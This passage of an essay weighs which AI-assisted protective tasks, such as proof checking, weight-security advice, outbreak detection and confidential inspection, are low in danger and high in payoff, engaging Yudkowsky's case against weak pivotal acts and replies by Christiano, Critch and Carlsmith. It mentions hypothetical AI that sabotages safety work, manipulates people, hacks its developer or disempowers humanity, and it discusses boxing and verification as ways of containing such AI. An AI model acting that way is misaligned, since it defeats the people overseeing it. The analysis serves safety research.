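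A task needs splitting if the two ends of its range describe different systems, because a broad label can cover very different tasks. Gekker and colleagues merged three projects into one priority called information and incident sharing, which appears among both the most important and the most cost-effective areas. The three projects' cost-effectiveness scores were 0.59, 0.14 and 0.08, so a funder who chose the label for its cost-effectiveness could end up paying for a project that scored about a seventh as high as the best one.

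A surprising winner can mean that a criterion is missing. In the manual's worked example, a family scores seven toasters and then buys the runner-up, partly because the winner is too long for their small kitchen. They had not included length in their criteria. In a ranking of protective AI tasks, the missing criterion could be whether a tool would help a small group seize power.

The hardest fault to see is that many scores may depend on the same assumption. Several of the zeros for added misuse depend on powerful models staying on public sale. If a government withdrew those models, the added danger of flaw-finding and unaided alignment projects could rise together, so their scores are not independent evidence. A funder can look for this fault by changing one assumption at a time and counting how many scores change.

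## Whether any task is both low in danger and high in payoff

Two tasks in the combined table score low on danger and high on payoff. Proving small critical programs correct and advising on weight security have danger scores of 0 and 1, and both have a payoff score of 3. But Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no AI weak enough to be safe could do enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. His claim and the table's scores could both be right, because he sets a much higher standard for payoff than the table does.

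### The argument against weak pivotal acts

A pivotal act ends the period of danger from AI, and a weak one would do so with an AI too limited to cause much harm. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, concludes that no such act exists (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He relies on three premises:

1. Stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI takes great power. Yudkowsky expects five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, so it isn't enough for the first to build only harmless systems. A sponge is perfectly safe, he writes, but building one doesn't stop a rival from causing a disaster six months later.
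2. An AI with that much power isn't safe through weakness. He compares it to a nuclear reactor core, which will melt down unless people actively maintain the features that keep it stable.
3. If a weak AI could do the job, people could do it now without AI. They can't, he argues, because the rivals they would have to stop are about as capable as they are.

His benchmark for the power required is an AI that could burn all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train most AI. He doesn't recommend doing this, and he describes the benchmark as a mild overestimate.

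If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows, because any act strong enough to stop everybody needs either a dangerous AI or no AI at all. Yudkowsky adds that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and haven't found one. This is weaker support, because the group that looked was fairly small and AI could do much less then.

Yudkowsky also has a milder position that a developer could act on. In a 2021 written conversation with Ngo, he said that people should look for the least dangerous and most easily aligned act that is still enough, which is close to MIRI's 2017 advice.

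Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would be even more dangerous than having an AI design microscopic machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He would therefore put alignment research, Carlsmith's first choice, near the bottom of the list. Anthropic's trial in August 2026 is some evidence against him, since its agents found useful alignment methods without dangerous skills. But they worked on failures that people could already measure, which is much easier than solving alignment as a whole.

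### Whether one act has to do everything

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejects the assumption, behind the premise about great power, that one developer has to do all the protecting. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that well-behaved AI can shorten the dangerous period in several ways, none of them decisive. It can advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up resources that a rogue AI would otherwise use to grow. Carlsmith credits Christiano with the idea behind what Carlsmith calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

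Small cuts can add up. Fifty measures that each removed 2% of the remaining risk would together lower a 20% risk to about 7%.

Christiano also thinks the search for a single act leads people towards bad plans. A company with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also impose any political order it liked, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He admits that getting strict limits on AI through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky's pessimism implies.

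Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act exists for a single actor, and concludes that no single actor should try. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines an "AI immune system" that many states and companies would build in separate pieces. They would make the internet far more secure and install devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. He doesn't promise that they would coordinate, but he thinks the attempt would cause less fear and racing than one laboratory's plan to do it all.

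Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this plan sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. These are fair questions, because dividing a plan among many institutions doesn't reduce the total force it needs. But no single institution or AI then has to control all of that force, which lowers the capability danger of each piece.

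Another commenter worried about false alarms. If the system checked a billion computers a day and made one mistake in a million, it would attack about 1,000 innocent machines daily.

### When small gains don't add up

*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* warns that many vague plans sound helpful but wouldn't end the danger even if people carried out all of them. A commenter there disagrees and compares AI safety to a nuclear power plant, where most of the safety comes from many layers that stop failures from spreading. The comparison holds only if the layers cover every serious way of failing. Suppose the fifty measures in the example all left the same half of the original 20% risk untouched. The total would fall only to about 14%, and no number of similar measures could bring it below 10%.

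The total danger may also grow while people work to reduce it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a future in which AIs reliably do what their owners intend but nobody carries out a pivotal act, and it predicts a growing number of AIs that can improve themselves. If five owners each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the total chance that year is about 5%. With 50 owners it is about 39%. Halving each owner's chance would lower this to about 22%, still far above the original 5%. This calculation is too pessimistic if the first owners use their AIs to strengthen everyone's defences, but it shows why protection has to improve as fast as the technology spreads.

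Safe AI might also be able to do most of the work but not the part that matters most. Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, a call for examples of research that AI might automate, supposes that 70% of alignment is easy to automate and 30% is too hard for AI to help with. If people alone would need ten years for all of it, automating the easy part instantly would still leave them three years of work, which would be too long if dangerous AI arrived in two. Ought quotes Yudkowsky, who thinks that asking a safely weak AI to do such work is like asking for "nonwet water".

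Christiano expects AI to help in small ways well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can, he thinks it will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Events since 2022 support him on timing, because AI already does useful alignment experiments and has not been able to overpower humanity. It is not yet clear whether AI can help with the hardest part of alignment research, which is probably conceptual work that people struggle to check.

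### What people could do but can't afford

Even if people could already do everything a weak AI can do, the AI could still be useful by doing it for much less money. At the rate researchers managed for the seL4 operating system, proving ten million lines of critical software correct would take more than 22,000 person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, that comes to over $4 billion. An AI with no skill that human experts lack could bring the total down to about $44 million if it did the work for 1% of the price, and a large charity could pay that.

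An AI with modest capabilities can also do a few things that people can't, such as inspecting a rival's data centre and then having its memory erased.

Yudkowsky's argument can still hold despite these examples, because it concerns a contest with rivals who can also buy cheap labour. If both sides can afford a hundred times as much work, perhaps neither gains an advantage. Cheap labour helps defenders most when attackers can't offset it by doing more work themselves. For example, a correct proof about a program stays correct however many attackers study it, although they may look for a way around the program. In a campaign to persuade voters, by contrast, opponents can answer every message with one of their own.

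Large amounts of AI labour can be dangerous too. Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes the usual argument that AI could overpower people by becoming vastly more intelligent than they are, which would let it hack software across the world, manipulate people and quickly become rich. But a million copies of a merely competent hacker could also do a lot of damage. A funder should therefore score the danger of all the copies together, taking into account what they can access. A million copies add little danger if they can only send proofs to a checker, but they could add a great deal if they have internet access and can coordinate.

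Christiano thinks early AI will do impressive technical projects by combining many small tasks. Developers would train AIs on tasks with quick feedback and then have them work together, at first alongside many people. He is replying to Yudkowsky's claim that safe, cheap practice can't prepare an AI for something as hard as a pivotal act. The reply is convincing for work that divides neatly, such as translating a program one file at a time, but less so when the danger comes from how the pieces fit together, because checking each piece would not reveal it.

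### Why danger and payoff tend to rise together

There are good reasons to expect the most protective tasks to need the most dangerous AI. Yudkowsky points out that a system trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Developers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't easily make it able to drive only red ones. Similarly, finding a flaw to repair takes about the same skill as finding one to exploit.

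Another reason is that many of the largest reductions in risk require stopping somebody who doesn't want to be stopped, so the AI has to outmatch capable people. An AI that can break into any rival's data centre can probably break into its developer's too.

Ngo doubted that the link was so strong. He thought an AI trained only to prove theorems might become far better than people at mathematics without any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that people tend to overestimate how separate such skills are when they don't know what the skills have in common. But he conceded that a fairly shallow system might prove one very hard theorem by memorising a huge number of patterns and searching widely.

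AI has become very good at proving theorems and has not tried to seize power as a result. But developers have mostly reached this level with general models, which tend to be good at many other things too, including hacking.

Across the ten tasks in the combined table, payoff is moderately correlated with the danger of harmful action by the AI. The correlation is about 0.4, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It drops to about −0.2 if expert-level alignment research is excluded. These numbers are very rough, since they come from ten judgements on coarse scales. Including tasks such as military enforcement, which the table leaves out, would strengthen the link. Still, among the less ambitious tasks, higher payoff doesn't seem to require much more danger.

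### What breaks the link

An AI system can provide protection without much danger if it uses a narrow skill, as an outbreak detector does. This advantage disappears if developers build the detector on top of a general model that is also capable in virology.

Another way is to ask for output that people or simple programs can check. *Relevant limited AI* describes an extreme case, in which an AI in a sealed box writes proofs of theorems that people have chosen. A simple program checks each proof, reports 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and throws the proof away. This is about as safe as a powerful AI could be, since one digit gives the AI little room to manipulate anyone.

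But nobody had a plan for preventing catastrophe with a theorem-proving machine. Mathematicians would love it, but it wouldn't stop anyone else from building a different kind of AI, and it couldn't identify which theorems are worth proving. In 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo that if theorem-proving alone could save the world, it would immediately become the obvious line of research. AI has since become much better at proofs, so what's missing is mainly a plan for using them to prevent catastrophe.

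In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building powerful AI that provably meets requirements people have written down, using advanced AI to construct the proofs and to work out how models function inside. They argue that this will soon be technically feasible and that no other path can guarantee control. If they are right, proving code correct would deserve a much higher payoff score than 3. For now, going from proofs about small programs to proofs about a whole AI system looks like a very large step. Nobody has found a way to specify "never manipulate users" as precisely as engineers can specify "never read outside the program's memory."

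Christiano thinks checking work is far easier than producing it in almost every field, which would make this route useful well beyond mathematics. Alignment research may be an important exception, because experts often disagree about which ideas are good.

The AI needed for protection is also less dangerous in domains that favour defence. If defending takes much less effort than attacking, the defender's AI doesn't have to be better than the attacker's. Otto.barten and Martin suggest that if AI could decisively favour defenders in the most important domains, the world might depend less on a pause that is hard to coordinate.

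Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic. He expects even powerful, well-behaved AIs to fail against rogue ones in many situations, partly because people won't trust the good AIs enough to let them act freely. He doubts that better cybersecurity, coordination and resilience would solve this. His doubts are about stopping a rogue AI, so defence could still work well against a criminal with a stolen password or a terrorist who fears being caught.

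### The sweet spot

Yudkowsky asks whether an AI would be safe without safeguards. Carlsmith's sweet spot, where AI can help greatly with safety but can't disempower humanity, takes safeguards into account. The same model could be inside the sweet spot if computer security is good and past it if security is poor. An AI can therefore fail Yudkowsky's test and still be usable, as long as people maintain the safeguards.

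Tasks need different levels of capability, so the range in which AI is useful without being too dangerous can differ from task to task. AI already seems capable enough to be useful for cyber defence, since it finds flaws much faster than maintainers can patch them. It probably can't yet do alignment research at the level of top experts, and the models that can will be closer to being too dangerous.

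A sweet spot might fail to help in three ways:

- It might not exist, if AI becomes dangerous as soon as it becomes very helpful, or sooner.
- It might be too brief. Imagine that the sweet spot lasts for four doublings in the length of task that AI can complete. At one doubling every seven months, people would have 28 months to use it. If AI sped up its own development to one doubling a month, they would have only four.
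- It might be unusable. People may be unable to get good safety work out of the AI even though it has the skill, because they can't judge the work or because the AI sabotages it.

The last two problems affect some tasks much more than others. Four months might be enough to run thousands of alignment experiments but not to install monitoring devices in the world's data centres. Collecting data, writing specifications or building hardware in advance would let people make better use of a short sweet spot. An AI that writes machine-checked proofs is also easier to use well than one that gives strategic advice.

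Carlsmith also worries that people may not know when they are in the sweet spot. If they pass its upper end without noticing, they enter what he calls the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it choosing not to. The danger increases if fewer AIs are needed to do this, or if they have more ways to do it. He thinks people might still get useful safety work from AI in this zone, but only if they have made real progress on shaping its motives.

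One response is to slow down on reaching the sweet spot and stay there as long as possible. If people can manage only one limited pause, they would then have very helpful AI during it. Carlsmith sees two weaknesses in this idea. Earlier pauses might make later ones easier, because governments would have practice and the necessary institutions. People also have reason to doubt a developer who races towards danger while promising to stop at the last moment. Stopping at the sweet spot is also frightening, since AI that can transform safety research can probably speed up capabilities research too.

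### Enough alone or large for its cost

A high payoff can mean that a task would be enough by itself to end the danger, which is Yudkowsky's standard, or that it removes a lot of risk for what it costs, which is usually what a funder wants to know.

A task can easily meet the second standard and fail the first. A $10 million project that lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9.98% would leave nearly all of the risk in place. But if the catastrophe would kill a million people, the project would save 200 lives on average, at $50,000 each. If it would kill eight billion, the average would rise to 1.6 million lives, at about $6 each.

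The table applies both standards to the strongest candidates.

| Task | What limits the danger | Large for its cost? | Enough alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving small critical programs correct | A checker rejects bad proofs | Probably, for widely used programs | No, because attackers can go around them |
| Advising on weight security | Staff make the changes | Yes, for companies with the newest models | No, because rivals can build their own models |
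| Detecting outbreaks | The skill is narrow | Probably, where a response plan exists | No, because it does nothing about AI takeover |
| Inspecting confidentially | The AI works in isolation and reports only a verdict | Yes, if the United States and China want limits | No, but it could be part of an agreement that is |
| Expert-level alignment research | Mainly human supervision | Possibly enormous, or negative | Possibly, if every developer uses the results |

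The first three tasks are low in danger and probably good value, which counts as high payoff by the funder's standard. No task seems to combine low danger with high payoff by Yudkowsky's standard, because the only one in the table that might be enough on its own needs a dangerous AI. That task also depends on developers who may not want the results.

Which standard matters more depends partly on how large the other risks are. Suppose a task eliminates one route to extinction that has a 5% chance of happening. If all the other routes together have a 10% chance, the task lowers the total risk by 4.5 percentage points. If they have a 95% chance, it lowers the total by only 0.25 points, because one of the others would probably cause extinction anyway. A reader who thinks catastrophe is unlikely therefore has good reason to value partial measures many times more than someone as pessimistic as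 Yudkowsky does.

Tasks that fail his standard separately may meet it together. A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* points out that delaying dangerous AI for six years isn't pivotal by itself, but becomes pivotal if someone has another plan that needs exactly six years to work. Confidential inspection could similarly help verify an agreement that delays dangerous AI long enough for alignment research to succeed. Secure model weights would make the research less dangerous in the meantime. The AI's task would also change, since researchers with six years could rely on weaker models and check more of the work themselves. Both the agreement and the research would have to succeed, so a funder who pays for one should find out who is paying for the other.
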